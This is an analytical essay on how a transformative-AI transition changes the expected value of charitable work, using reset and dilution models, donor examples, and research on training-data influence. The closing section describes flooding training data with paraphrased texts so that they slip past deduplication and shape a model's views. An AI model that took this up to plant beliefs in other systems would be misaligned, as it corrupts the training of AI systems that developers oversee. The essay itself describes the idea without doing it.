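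These percentages depend on the range of feedback values chosen for the simulations, and Sytsma doesn't present them as forecasts. The simulations draw the feedback of the technology gap on itself evenly from −0.3 to 0.5. More than 60% of that range is positive, so in most runs a lead in AI reinforces itself by assumption. Those runs account for 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Someone who thinks that rivals will copy advances quickly should expect convergence much more often than one time in five.

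The finding about reversibility depends less on those odds, because it compares runs with self-reinforcing technology to runs without it. Sytsma tested packages of policies that the follower might use to restrict the leader's technology and hardware once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest package prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of those with it.

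A gap between blocs affects a social movement mainly through where its members live. If two blocs are equal in size and a movement has 2% of the influence in one and none in the other, it has 1% overall. If influence follows income and the movement's home bloc becomes a hundred times as rich as the other, its overall share rises to almost 2%. If the other bloc becomes a hundred times as rich instead, the movement's share falls to about 0.02%, even though it may have done exactly the same work in both cases.

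### Concentrated power and moral trade

A race with only one winner also weakens the assumption that results are proportional to influence. In the lottery, a group with 2% of the influence had a 2% chance of winning, but contests often favour the stronger side more than proportionally. If each side's chance were proportional to the square of its influence, and the advocates held 2 units against a single rival's 98, their chance would be 4 in 9,608, or about 0.04%. If a small group has already won, everyone outside it may have no chance.

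Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes a related argument that concentrated power is one of the main obstacles to a good future. The fewer people who hold power, the less likely any of them is to hold a given moral view, including the correct one. Majority rule can also shut out a minority, since the majority may ban things the minority values highly even if the majority cares little about them.

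According to the essay, there is reason for hope because people with different values can trade. A collector who badly wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar might get most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most current owners would rather have the money. Similarly, in a moral trade, people who care about the welfare of digital minds could pay a largely indifferent majority to treat those minds better, if doing so is cheap.

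In the example of the advocates with 2 units out of 1,000, the units can represent wealth. If giving up cages everywhere would cost everyone else 1 unit, the advocates could offer 1.5 and end the use of cages, despite holding only 0.2% of the world's resources. But if they want to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy animals, and other groups want the same space just as much for something else, nobody has a reason to sell cheaply, and the advocates end up with roughly 0.2% of the space.

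Forethought makes the same distinction. A group gains most from trade when other groups care about different things. It gains little when several groups each want as many resources as they can get, unless one use of those resources satisfies more than one of them. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The timing of a bargain could also matter, because people who are already very rich have fewer unmet wants that take few resources to satisfy.

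Advanced AI might make such bargains easier by finding them and enforcing the contracts, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to make threats. Anyone who learns that advocates will pay to spare animals has a reason to threaten to mistreat more of them. The advocates could lose much of their wealth to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. On views that give more weight to suffering than to happiness, a few threats carried out could cancel most of what trade achieves.

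To strike any bargain, advocates would also need to keep some wealth or legal protection through the transition, because a ruler who already controls everything has no need to buy anything from them.

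## When do the two models give the same expected value?

Two donors can disagree about what an AI transition will do to a project and still agree on the project's expected value. Suppose the project produces one unit of benefit a year for 40 years, and the transition comes at the end of year 10. One donor thinks there is a 60% chance that the transition wipes out all the remaining benefit and a 40% chance that it leaves the benefit alone. She expects either 10 units or 40, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22. The other donor is sure that the transition will remove 60% of the later benefit. He expects 10 units before the transition and 0.4 units a year for the 30 years after it, for a total of 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22.

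This works for any numbers. If we know B and A, and only the retention factor f is uncertain, then:

**E[B + f × A] = B + E[f] × A**

E is the expected value, the average over all possibilities weighted by their probabilities. The right-hand side depends on f only through its average. If f can only be 0 or 1, its average is the chance that it is 1, so a 60% chance of total loss gives an average of 0.4. A certain loss of 60% gives the same average, and so does a mixture such as a 20% chance of a reset and an 80% chance of losing half.

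The same holds for effects that fade over time. The survival probability in Tarsney's reset model, e^(−rt), is also the fraction of an effect that remains after t years if the effect is certain to shrink at a rate of r a year. Friedman and colleagues give the example of teaching a generation of leaders how to defuse nuclear crises, where the lessons disappear as those leaders retire. They consider this qualitatively different from a nullifying event and worry that Tarsney's estimates of r leave it out. It can be included by adding the rate of fading to r. If the lessons fade at 2% a year and there is also a 3% yearly risk of a reset, their expected effect shrinks at 5% a year.

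A donor who knows the average of f therefore often doesn't need to settle which model is right. This requires that value is linear (twice the effect is twice as good), that she is risk-neutral (she ranks projects by expected value alone), and that the amount that survives is independent of how much is at stake.

### Risk and thresholds

Suppose the donor is cautious, and her satisfaction rises with the square root of the good her project does. A possible reset then gives her an expected satisfaction of 0.6 × √10 + 0.4 × √40, or about 4.43, which is what she would get from a guaranteed 19.6 units. Dilution gives her a guaranteed 22 units, so she would give up as much as 2.4 units of benefit to face dilution instead of a possible reset.

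Thresholds can reverse this preference. For example, an animal sanctuary with high fixed costs might have to close if it loses more than half its income. If the transition is certain to leave it with 40% of its income, it closes, and the project is worth only the 10 units from before the transition. If it has a 40% chance of keeping all its income instead, the project's expected value is still 22 units, so the sanctuary is better off with the gamble.

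The cautious donor's preference also depends on what she is cautious about. The gap between 19.6 and 22 remains if she wants to be confident that her own project made a difference, but most of it disappears if she cares about the total amount of good in the world. Suppose the rest of the world contains 10,000 units whatever she does. The square root is almost a straight line between 10,010 and 10,040, so the gamble is worth about 21.99 units to her.

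Tarsney takes this further in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), where the amount of good in the rest of the world is itself uncertain. He relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. In his example, Methuselah must choose between two prospects of happy life. If nothing else affects his total, Tarsney thinks he may reasonably choose either. But if Methuselah will also receive an unknown amount of happy or unhappy life from a box, one prospect can come to dominate the other, and he should then choose it however he feels about risk.

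Dominance doesn't rank either donor's project above the other, because both have an expected value of 22. If the chance of full survival were 45% instead of 40%, the gamble's expected value would be 23.5. With enough uncertainty of the right kind about the rest of the world, even a cautious donor might then have to prefer the gamble to a certain 22.

### When survival depends on the stakes

An analyst might estimate how much of an effect will survive, estimate the stakes separately, and multiply the two. This gives the right answer only if they are uncorrelated. In general:

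**E[f × V] = E[f] × E[V] + Cov(f, V)**

The last term is the covariance of f and V. It is positive if more of the effect tends to survive when the stakes are high, and negative if less survives.

Suppose there are two equally likely futures, with stakes of 1,000 in one and 10 in the other. The effect keeps 0.1 of its size in one of them and 0.7 in the other. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that full survival would be worth the whole of V. (For a real project, everything below would shrink in proportion.) The average stakes are 505 and the average retention is 0.4, so multiplying the averages gives 202. The true answer depends on which retention goes with which future:

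| | Stakes of 1,000 | Stakes of 10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More survives when stakes are low | 0.1 | 0.7 | 53.5 |
| Retention is independent of stakes | 0.4 on average | 0.4 on average | 202 |
| More survives when stakes are high | 0.7 | 0.1 | 350.5 |

A negative covariance seems likely for many ordinary projects, because the futures with the most at stake may be the ones that AI changes most. For example, the effects of a campaign about hens are less likely to last in a world where most minds are digital.

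The dilution model can itself produce a negative covariance between retention and stakes. Suppose the total amount of influence will grow either tenfold or a thousandfold, with equal probability, and the stakes will grow by the same factor from a starting value of 1. A group whose own influence stays fixed keeps a tenth of its share in one case and a thousandth in the other. The fraction it keeps multiplied by the stakes is 1 in both cases, so the expected value is 1. Average retention is 0.0505 and the average stakes are 505, so multiplying the averages would give 25.5, which is more than 25 times too high. But 25.5 would be correct for a reset with the same average retention, in which the effect had a 5.05% chance of surviving intact regardless of the stakes.

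There are also reasons to expect a positive covariance, at least for work on humanity's survival. Tarsney thinks his more optimistic assumptions would naturally go together, so a civilisation with few nullifying events would also settle space faster and get more value from each star. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a civilisation with superintelligent AI would probably face fewer extinction events, which would make it more valuable to get that AI right. If so, multiplying the averages would undervalue the work.

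### More than one transition

The two models give the same expected value when the fraction of an effect that dilution preserves at each transition equals the probability of avoiding a reset. If dilution preserves 40% of an effect at each transition, some of it always remains, but after five transitions that is only 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If each transition instead has a 60% chance of erasing the effect completely, the effect has about a 1% chance of surviving all five at full size, so the expected remainder is also about 1%.

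Now suppose the project could do 30 units of good in every era between transitions, forever. Its expected benefits after the first transition are 12 units, then 4.8, then 1.92, and so on. This infinite series adds up to 20. With the 10 units from before the first transition, the project is worth 30 units, even though its effect never reaches zero under dilution.

With a retention of 0.4, later eras would contribute more than earlier ones only if the stakes grew more than two and a half times at each transition. Steady expansion into space wouldn't be enough, because any constant hazard rate eventually outweighs the growth in Tarsney's cubic model. With one nullifying event every 100,000 years on average, the extinction grant's expected yearly benefit peaks after about 300,000 years, and 99% of its total value arrives within about a million years.

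A floor, a level below which f never falls, could preserve value for much longer. Suppose 5% of the effect is permanent and the other 95% shrinks to 40% of its size at each transition. After five transitions, about 6% of the effect is left, which is not much more than the 1% left without a floor. The difference becomes large over many eras. If a hundred eras worth 30 units each follow the first transition, the project produces about 20 units in them without the floor and 169 with it, and 150 of those come from the permanent 5%.

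A floor could exist if some choice became locked in, for instance if star systems stayed forever with whoever first claimed them. Uncertainty can also put a floor under the expected value. An advocate who thinks there is a 5% chance that no transition will ever affect her project should expect the same 169 units, even though she thinks the project will more likely fade away. A floor and a small chance of permanence have the same expected value, just as dilution and a possible reset do.

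### Uncertainty about which model is right

An advocate who can't decide between the models can average them too. Suppose an essay would do 10 units of good before the transition and, if its effect survived in full, a million units afterwards. She is 90% confident that the transition will be a complete reset. She gives the other 10% to a dilution model in which 1% of the effect survives. The expected benefit after the transition is:

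**0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000**

This is a hundred times the benefit before the transition, even though she thinks the later benefit will probably be zero. The earlier 10 units would count for more only if she were more than 99.9% sure of a reset. However, the result depends on the potential million units of later benefit. With the same credences, a pledge that could do at most 30 units of good after the transition would have an expected later benefit of only 0.03 units, which she could safely ignore.

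Tarsney gets much more extreme results in the same way. He combines his one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles the stars with a one-in-a-million chance that each star would then support vast numbers of happy simulated minds. The combined probability is one in a billion, but that is enough to make the extinction grant worth more than a thousand public-health grants. An anonymous reviewer suggested that the probability of such a future might be as small as 10^−1000. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident but admits the evidence doesn't settle the question.

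Many people distrust a calculation in which an unlikely possibility determines the result. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) treats fanaticism as oversensitivity to the stakes a theory assigns and undersensitivity to the theory's probability. The paper is about choosing between ethical theories, but its remedies can be tried on models of a transition. One remedy is a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme verdicts at both ends and averages the rest. Another is to use the median.

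Trimming affects dilution and reset differently even when their expected values match. If the advocate discards the best 1% and the worst 1% of outcomes by probability, the result depends on what the "1%" means. If dilution is true and certain to leave exactly 1% of the essay's effect, she has a 10% chance of 10,000 units, and trimming lowers the expected later benefit from 1,000 to about 918. If the 1% is instead the chance that the whole effect survives, she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million units, and trimming lowers the expected later benefit to zero. Someone who discounts small probabilities therefore needs to know whether an effect will shrink or has a small chance of surviving whole.

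Using the median protects her completely from fanaticism but ignores a lot that matters. The gamble at the start of this section had a 60% chance of yielding 10 units and a 40% chance of yielding 40. Its median is 10, so the 40% chance of 30 more units would not affect how she values it.

A 10% credence in dilution is also far higher than the probabilities that usually raise concerns about fanaticism. Tarsney's case for the extinction grant could depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10^−18 or less, though with more optimistic inputs, reversing it might require ignoring probabilities of 10^−8 or more. He argues from stochastic dominance that uncertainty about the rest of the world is probably great enough to require the grant anyway when it has the higher expected value, but he regards the case as borderline.

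### Whether a small remaining effect helps or harms

The estimate of 1,000 units depends on the assumption that whatever survives of the essay does good. Some people who would count effects after the transition as zero object that this is a bet on a tiny effect that could just as easily do harm. Suppose the surviving 1% is equally likely to do 10,000 units of good or 10,000 units of harm. The expected later benefit is then 0.1 × (0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 10,000) = 0, and the essay is worth only its original 10 units. Higher stakes don't change this, because they increase the possible good and the possible harm equally.

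Greaves's *Cluelessness* explains when this symmetry is justified. In its example, someone helps an old lady across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds. The delay affects who meets whom and eventually which children are conceived. Different people then live, and they affect other lives in turn. This counts against the suggestion by the philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart that remote consequences fade away like ripples on a pond. We also shouldn't expect the good and bad consequences to cancel out. If each one is equally likely to add or subtract a unit, the typical distance of their total from zero grows with the square root of their number.

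The expected value of these effects can still be exactly zero. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might leaving her on the pavement, and we have no reason to think either is more likely.

Greaves thinks the symmetry fails when there are real reasons on both sides. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetric, so we can't assume that they balance.

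The essay may be in the same position, and an imbalance too small for almost anyone to detect would greatly change its expected value. If its surviving effect has a 50.5% chance of being good, the expected later benefit is 10 units, which doubles the essay's value. At 49.5%, it is minus 10 units, which cancels the good the essay did before the transition.

Tarsney raises a related doubt. Humanity's survival would have an expected value close to zero only if the good and bad possibilities balanced almost exactly, and he finds that improbable. The same doubt applies to the essay if there are real reasons on both sides. But rejecting an exact balance doesn't show whether the good possibilities outweigh the bad. Friedman and colleagues object that Tarsney's own treatment of uncertainty leaves out much of the bad side. It allows for enormous happy populations around other stars, but not for the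 possibility that disastrous futures, such as factory farming spread across space or vast numbers of suffering simulated minds, outweigh the more modest good ones. They don't think correcting this would overturn his conclusion, and they note that such futures could strengthen the case for work to prevent them.

We can represent this kind of ignorance with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If the advocate can say only that the chance of a good effect is between 49% and 52%, the essay's total expected value is between −10 and 50 units. Suppose she could instead fund a project certain to produce 20 units. On the most permissive rule that Greaves considers, an option is acceptable unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Each option here has the higher expected value at some probabilities, so both are acceptable and the rule doesn't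 favor either. Greaves is only exploring this approach, and she allows that the right response may be to settle on a single probability.

The best reply to the objection is that for some effects we can say why the good outcome is more likely. Greaves counts even a very improbable effect as foreseeable if we have overall reason to think that one choice makes it more likely than another. So an effect can be unlikely without its sign being unknown. Suppose a charity trains people who care about animals, and a few of them still have some influence after the transition. They could do harm, but we would need a special reason to think their concern for animals would usually make things worse. If their concern made a good effect 60% likely, the expected later benefit would be 200 units, using the essay's other numbers.

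A fund could be valuable even if its donor had no idea today which projects would help. Suppose the 1% of the fund that survives is equally likely to do 10,000 units of good or 10,000 units of harm, but she will learn which before she spends it. She can refuse to spend it in the harmful case, so the expected later benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 500 instead of zero. This assumes that she still controls the money and understands the new world well enough to tell whether spending it would help or harm.

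A reason we can state is still weaker evidence than it seems. People who design a project think hard about how it could help, and may spend far less time on how it could backfire. Nobody will have thought of some of the important possibilities in a transformed world, either. An advocate who can describe how a project could bring a lasting benefit has grounds for going above 50%, but how far above depends on how hard she has looked for ways it could do harm.

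## Is the transition one event, and which effects does it remove entirely?

The calculations so far mostly put the AI transition on a single date. In 2025, a team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, argued that this assumption is probably wrong and that it underlies much of the belief that AI makes other charitable work useless.

The team attacks the argument that AI will make earlier work moot whether it goes well or badly, so only work on AI is worth doing. According to this argument, if AI goes well, a superintelligent system that shares human aims will eradicate malaria and end factory farming, so the charities now working on those problems will turn out to have been unnecessary. If AI goes badly, everyone will be dead and those charities won't matter either.

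The possibility of an AI catastrophe reduces the expected value of earlier work only in proportion to its probability. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten, a figure he has since revised slightly. On that estimate, work on health or animals could still matter in the other nine cases in ten.

For the case where the transition goes well, the team asks how intelligence alone would solve problems that also require new laws or changes in what people eat. Malaria may be one of the easier cases, because no industry will use AI to defend it. Meat companies, however, will have AI too, and a system that faithfully served most people's current tastes might make factory farms larger and more profitable.

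The team originally argued that companies would need years to build enough plants for lab-grown meat. Michael St Jules replied that AI could design much better processes, that investors might be far richer by then, and that companies could build many plants at once, perhaps within a couple of years. Hayley Clatterbuck, answering for the team, agreed that building production capacity is not a significant bottleneck. She now bases the argument mainly on social and legal barriers, but admits that very cheap substitutes might change the culture quickly.

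### Many changes instead of one

The team prefers to think of the transition as many events, spread over time and place, that affect different things in different ways. This changes the calculation even if each event is a reset.

The pledge that does 100 units of good a year for forty years does only 1,000 units if a single reset comes in year 10. Suppose instead that its hens live in five countries, 20,000 in each, and that a cheaper way of making egg protein ends hen farming in one country in year 10 and in another every five years after that, until the last in year 30. Each country has a complete reset, but the pledge does 2,000 units of good, the same as if a single transition in year 10 had left it with an f of one third. Someone who looked only at the worldwide total would see a gradual decline.

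The team concedes that one event could still dominate. If an AI system learned to improve itself and soon became superintelligent, that could change everything that came later.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A slow change can still be total, as it was when tractors replaced plough oxen. A slow transition therefore gives earlier work more time to do good, but it might still erase all of that work's effects in the end.

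### Russell's forecast about the bomb

The team uses a 1951 prediction by Bertrand Russell as a historical case. Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end in one of three ways: human life would be over, a catastrophic fall in population would have returned the survivors to barbarism, or a single government with a monopoly of the major weapons would rule the world. None of these happened. The team adds that conventional weapons, traditional diplomacy and international accords from before the bomb still mattered, even in the areas that nuclear weapons disrupted most.

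Russell's mistake is weak evidence about AI. He may have described real dangers that the world was lucky to escape, and nobody would survive to record that a forecast of extinction was correct. The reason he was wrong may also not apply to AI. Nuclear weapons destroy cities only if used, and governments have had strong reasons not to use them since 1945, whereas companies make money by using AI as widely as they can.

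The survival of diplomacy in the nuclear age is better evidence, because it concerns what happened to earlier work. But AI might be able to do a diplomat's job, which a bomb can't, so an AI transition could replace the people and institutions that preserved older achievements during the nuclear age.

The analogy also rests on one case, which the team picked because the forecast failed. It supports the team's limited conclusion that we should keep some credence in earlier work having lasting effects of its own, but it doesn't establish whether that credence should be 5% or 50%.

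### Can one percentage cover every cause?

A commenter on the team's argument suggested, as a compromise, that transformative AI might remove 50 to 90% of the expected value of other causes without making them useless. Even if work on factory farming kept 30% of its value, the loss could justify moving a lot of money to AI.

Clatterbuck agreed that the chance of AI solving a problem can substantially reduce the value of many projects. But she didn't want to replace one blanket rule with another, because AI might also make a problem worse or raise the stakes of current decisions. A project that addresses such a problem could have an f above 1.

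One of her examples is making it harder to buy the ingredients for biological weapons. She thinks this helps somewhat today, but that the main obstacle for attackers is knowledge. Suppose 1% of would-be attackers have the knowledge, half of those could get the ingredients, and a control on sales would stop half of that group. The control then stops 0.25% of would-be attackers. If AI gave the knowledge to 50% of them, the same control would stop 12.5%, and f would be 50. (The numbers are invented, but any large rise in knowledge has the same kind of effect.)

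Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, gives an example from his work funding alternatives to meat. If AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, policy and regulatory advocacy looks better, because it addresses obstacles that faster research would not remove. He thinks funders outside AI have mostly not adjusted their strategies for this.

Another commenter doubted that such cases are common, arguing that an idea that looked great before anyone considered AI will generally not look much better afterwards. Regression to the mean is a good reason to agree with him. Funders chose their current projects because they looked best in a world without transformative AI, so the best of them will tend to look worse when the assumptions change, just as the students with the top marks in one exam usually do a little worse in the next. An average f below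 1 is therefore a sensible starting point, though the f of an individual project may be far from that average.

Rethink Priorities (2026) has since set its own discount for a fund it runs, which divides donations among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. The fund's model, which allows for uncertainty about AI, takes 40% off the value of work on animals, pandemics and nuclear weapons alike. One of the people behind the model said he informally asked several people what discount seemed right and then used his own judgement. He also said that raising the discount to 90% wouldn't send much more money to AI.

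He thinks it is more important to distinguish a smaller effect from a lower chance of having any effect, and to consider when each cause's benefits arrive. He can also imagine separate discounts for pandemics and nuclear weapons, since some of the worst outcomes from AI would happen through them. Until then, the shared 40% discount makes all the projects it covers look worse beside work on AI but doesn't change their order.

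### Will McDonald's keep its pledge?

Lewis Bollard challenged the advice from Lizka and West to count later effects as zero. He described six scenarios for 2050, using McDonald's cage-free promise as his example. The promise is irrelevant in the first three and could last in the others, and he didn't think the first three were obviously more likely. Michael Dickens then offered rough probabilities.

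| The world in 2050 | Could the pledge still matter? | Dickens's probability |
|---|---|---|
| No physical humans are left | No | 65% |
| Humans remain but eat very different food, such as cultivated meat | No | 15% |
| People eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's | No | Low |
| The world changes radically but McDonald's survives | Yes | Low |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matters about as much as the internet | Yes | Almost zero |
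| There is no AGI | Yes | 15% |

The 65% consists of a 50% chance that everyone dies and a 15% chance of something like humans becoming computer uploads. The stated figures add up to 95%, which leaves about 5% for the third and fourth rows together. If the pledge keeps its whole effect wherever the table has a "yes", it has a 15 to 20% chance of surviving. Its expected later value is then 15 to 20% of the 3,000 units in the running example, or 450 to 600 units. This reduction comes entirely from averaging over worlds where the pledge keeps all of its effect and worlds where it keeps none.

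Most of that fraction comes from the last row, in which there is no transition. Without that row, the pledge's chance of surviving on Dickens's numbers is at most 5 in 85, or about 6%. Dickens says that near-term work for animals shouldn't be discounted to zero, but he is close to Lizka and West about what happens after a transition. Someone who thought all six worlds equally likely would get a much higher figure. If they left out the last two rows, because an AGI no more important than the internet wouldn't be transformative, the pledge would survive in one world out of four.

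Bollard and West disagree most sharply about the fourth row. Bollard expects people to go on wanting cheap, tasty, convenient food, and can't see why McDonald's would drop its egg policy even if it fired all its staff. West answers that companies already feel justified in abandoning their pledges when egg prices rise by about 40%, so a new economic order with robots in charge would give them an even better excuse. Even if McDonald's kept its pledge, he doubts that battery cages would remain the most profitable way to farm hens in a world that could run restaurants without people, and whatever replaced them might be crueller. West says he doesn't hold any of this strongly and is arguing only that advocates shouldn't assume the pledge will last.

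The price argument shows that some companies break their pledges when keeping them becomes expensive, though Danone and Hershey have kept theirs. It is less convincing for a very rich world, where the extra cost of a cage-free egg might be too small for anyone to notice. But the pledge might still make no difference there because, as St Jules points out, such rich customers might pay for cage-free eggs, or accept laws requiring them, without any campaign. So even the "yes" in the fourth row is doubtful.

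Having many pledges protects a campaigner against companies that break their word, but hardly at all against the first two rows of the table. If everyone dies or stops eating eggs, every pledge fails at once. With ten pledges that each have an independent 20% chance of surviving, her chance of losing them all is about 11%, but it rises to 80% if all ten survive or fail together.

### Decay that follows change instead of the calendar

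Vasco Grilo, who also commented on the advice from Lizka and West, believes effects decay faster when there is more change. He would treat transformative AI as raising the discount rate, so the number of years that have passed matters less than how much has happened in them.

We can write this as:

**Fraction remaining = e^(−k × C)**

Here C is the number of ordinary years' worth of change since the intervention, and k is the rate at which effects fade in an ordinary year. Grilo considers a typical discount rate of 3% a year reasonable given his fairly long timelines, so let k be 3%.

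In this model, a reset is attenuation caused by an enormous amount of change happening at once. In 2025, Lizka and West thought the world might change more by 2030, in some relevant way, than it had since 1800. That would be 225 ordinary years' worth of change, and about 0.1% of an effect would remain. They also saw some chance that the world would change no more between 2025 and 2050 than it had between 1990 and 2025. That would be 35 years' worth of change, and 35% of the effect would remain. So the same effect could be practically gone after five years or still have a third of its strength after twenty-five.

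The difficulty lies in C, because nobody has a unit for change and different effects respond to different kinds of change. Dickens expects that a decade after transformative AI, nothing will resemble McDonald's, just as nothing in the Middle Ages did. St Jules replies that most of the same people will still be alive ten years later and will have kept many of their tastes and habits. He suspects that values shift mainly because older generations die and younger ones grow up with different views. If so, public attitudes to eating animals would change at roughly the pace of births and deaths, however fast the technology moved, and AI that greatly extended human lives could slow that change further.

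C therefore needs a separate estimate for each effect. For the egg pledge, it includes changes in food technology, which could be very fast, and changes in what customers want, which could be slow. C also depends on place. Lizka and West wonder whether some communities will go on looking fairly normal, as the Amish do today.

### Which effects have a threshold?

An AI transition is most likely to erase effects that have a natural threshold, a point at which they stop entirely instead of shrinking. The type of effect often makes clear whether it has a threshold, but estimating the chance that a transition will push it past that point nearly always requires judgement.

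Preventing human extinction has the clearest threshold, which is why Tarsney's all-or-nothing model suits it. That placement needs no judgement.

Laws and pledges have thresholds because somebody can repeal or withdraw them. A law is probably harder to remove, since a company's board can drop a pledge on its own while a legislature has to assemble a majority. Lizka and West expect parts of American law to be unusually likely to last through a transition. They also mention dockworkers whose negotiated contracts keep them paid after their work is automated. But a law, like a pledge, can outlast its effect, and that effect can shrink gradually if enforcement weakens while the text stays the same.

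The effect of publishing knowledge can end abruptly, even though the knowledge itself is hard to destroy. Suppose researchers publish a treatment in 2027 that AI systems would have found in 2032. Their work makes the treatment available five years earlier, but it makes no difference after 2032, even if doctors still use the treatment. How soon AI would catch up is a guess, and it probably depends on the kind of knowledge. The Rethink Priorities team gives the example of finding out how many farmed chickens have sore feet. Paying people to look might remain cheaper for a while than fitting barns with sensors. Knowledge about a particular setting also gradually becomes less useful as the setting changes, whereas evidence about what makes chickens suffer should stay useful as long as there are chickens like today's.

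Programmes that put knowledge to use are more fragile than the knowledge itself, and a single political event can remove their effects. Conrad recalls that global-health funders mostly failed to plan for a second Trump presidency, which had about a 50% chance beforehand, and that the new administration then abolished USAID, the American aid agency. HIV treatments worked as well as before, but many of the people and clinics delivering them lost their funding.

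Invested money usually gains or loses purchasing power by degrees, but an owner can lose all of it at once if a government stops recognising their claim. Donors have very little evidence about how likely a transition is to lead to confiscation, so any estimate is a judgement.

The effect of training people probably fades gradually too, as some retire, some change fields, and the rest may have less influence. The Rethink Priorities team warns that a field which stops work to wait for AI will lose expertise and might have nobody left to help later. Some skills may also transfer better than others. In the discussion of the 40% discount, one commenter guessed that biosecurity specialists would find new uses for their skills more easily than animal advocates would. But if AI made human expertise worthless, the effect of training people would have a threshold as well.

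Public attitudes seem the least likely to disappear in one step, because no board or parliament can repeal them. That is a judgement about how people change their minds, and it could be wrong if AI systems are very persuasive. Even if most of a change in attitudes survives, its effect may not, because attitudes often affect policy through votes. Suppose a campaign raises support for a ban on cages from 41% to 51%, and support slips back to 49% during the transition. Four fifths of the change in opinion remains, but the ban no longer has majority support.

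## Does influence on an AI system shrink with one's share of its training data?

An author who wants AI systems to treat animals well can publish an essay and hope that the systems learn from it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a dilemma for this plan, using an essay that argues for atheism as his example. If an AI system adopts a weighted average of all the views on religion in its training text, the essay is "a drop in the ocean". If a superintelligent system thinks the question through for itself, it would get far beyond anything the essay could add.

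The first possibility is dilution, in which the essay keeps a tiny influence. The second is a reset, because the system reaches the same conclusion with or without the essay. Alexander thinks writing for AI systems makes sense only between these two, when a good essay can still stand out from millions of careless comments and the system can't yet do better by itself. He asks what theory of AI motivation would produce such a case but doesn't offer one.

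The argument for a reset is most convincing for factual writing. Chatbots sometimes refer people to Alexander's posts, but he expects that in a few years they will review the evidence equally well without him. The argument is less convincing for values. A system that reasons about how to treat hens needs some starting view of whether their suffering matters, and it may get that view from its training text. Further reasoning could then build on the essay's influence instead of erasing it. Nobody can test this on a superintelligent system yet, but experiments on existing models provide some evidence about dilution.

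### How small is one author's share?

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama 3 models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). If a prolific author had a million tokens online, or roughly ten short books, that text would make up about 7 in every 100 million of those tokens. A single essay of 3,000 tokens would make up 2 in every 10 billion.

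Shares this small could still be valuable if the stakes were large enough and influence fell no faster than the share. Suppose n of the N tokens in a collection make a certain point. If influence depends only on the share, n/N, doubling N while n stays fixed has the same effect as halving n. If influence depends only on n, increasing N doesn't weaken it.

### Models remember less from a larger collection

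Wei and colleagues tested whether models memorize a text less well when it makes up a smaller share of their training data. They inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into two collections of English text, one of 100 billion tokens and one of 500 billion. They chose at random how often each item appeared, from not at all to 256 times. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller collection and 0.016% of the larger one. On nearly all the tests, when items appeared equally often in both collections, models trained on the larger one memorized them less well.

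This is good evidence that the amount of other text matters, because the inserted text was the same in both collections. It doesn't show that memory is exactly proportional to share. If it were, making up for five times as much text would take five times as many copies.

Timing also mattered. The finished model had not memorised insertions that came only in the first quarter of training, but when they came only in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. Two essays with the same share of the training data could therefore have very different effects, depending on when each appears in training, which their authors don't control.

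A model can also remember a text without acting on it. Some of the inserted items came from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. When Wei and colleagues presented those items in a new format, the models did worse on them than on items they had never been trained on. The models also memorised chat logs but did barely better than chance at identifying the personality of the person chatting. An essay's wording could likewise stay in a model without changing what the model recommends.

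Varied wording may help a text influence a model. At high levels of repetition, a model trained on many paraphrases of a biography was better at supplying personal details from a name alone than a model trained on exact copies. Alexander expects a few savvy people to publish thousands of related novels to get their views into AI systems. If they publish copies, developers can remove the duplicates, as the makers of the collection that Wei and colleagues used had already done, but paraphrases are harder to catch.

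### When dilution becomes a reset

Influence can also fall much faster than the share of training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested how many of the facts models learned. A model with 410 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got about 80% right when biographies made up 40% of the text, but almost nothing right when their share was a quarter smaller, at 30%.

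Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still learned almost none of them. Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Training uses that capacity where it most improves the prediction of text, and learning a rare fact doesn't improve prediction enough until the fact's share of the text is high enough. They found the same jump when they trained models to calculate the slope of a line, so the pattern isn't limited to memorised facts.

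The thresholds of about 30% don't apply to commercial models. The threshold falls as models grow, and the 70-million-parameter model had to store 320,000 biographies with five facts each. Wei and colleagues, whose models had 1 or 8 billion parameters, detected the effect of some test questions that appeared only once. But a large model could still have a threshold for a difficult lesson, such as a moral view that most of its training text ignores.

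If so, advocates might do better to make a few points often than many points rarely. Gu and colleagues got models to remember more biographies by removing some from the training data, so that the rest appeared more often, and by adding shorter versions of the same facts.

Even if there is a threshold, a single essay still has some value in expectation, because nobody knows where the threshold is. The essay will almost certainly change nothing, but it has a small chance of tipping the model, just as one more supporter could tip a close vote.

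### A constant number of documents
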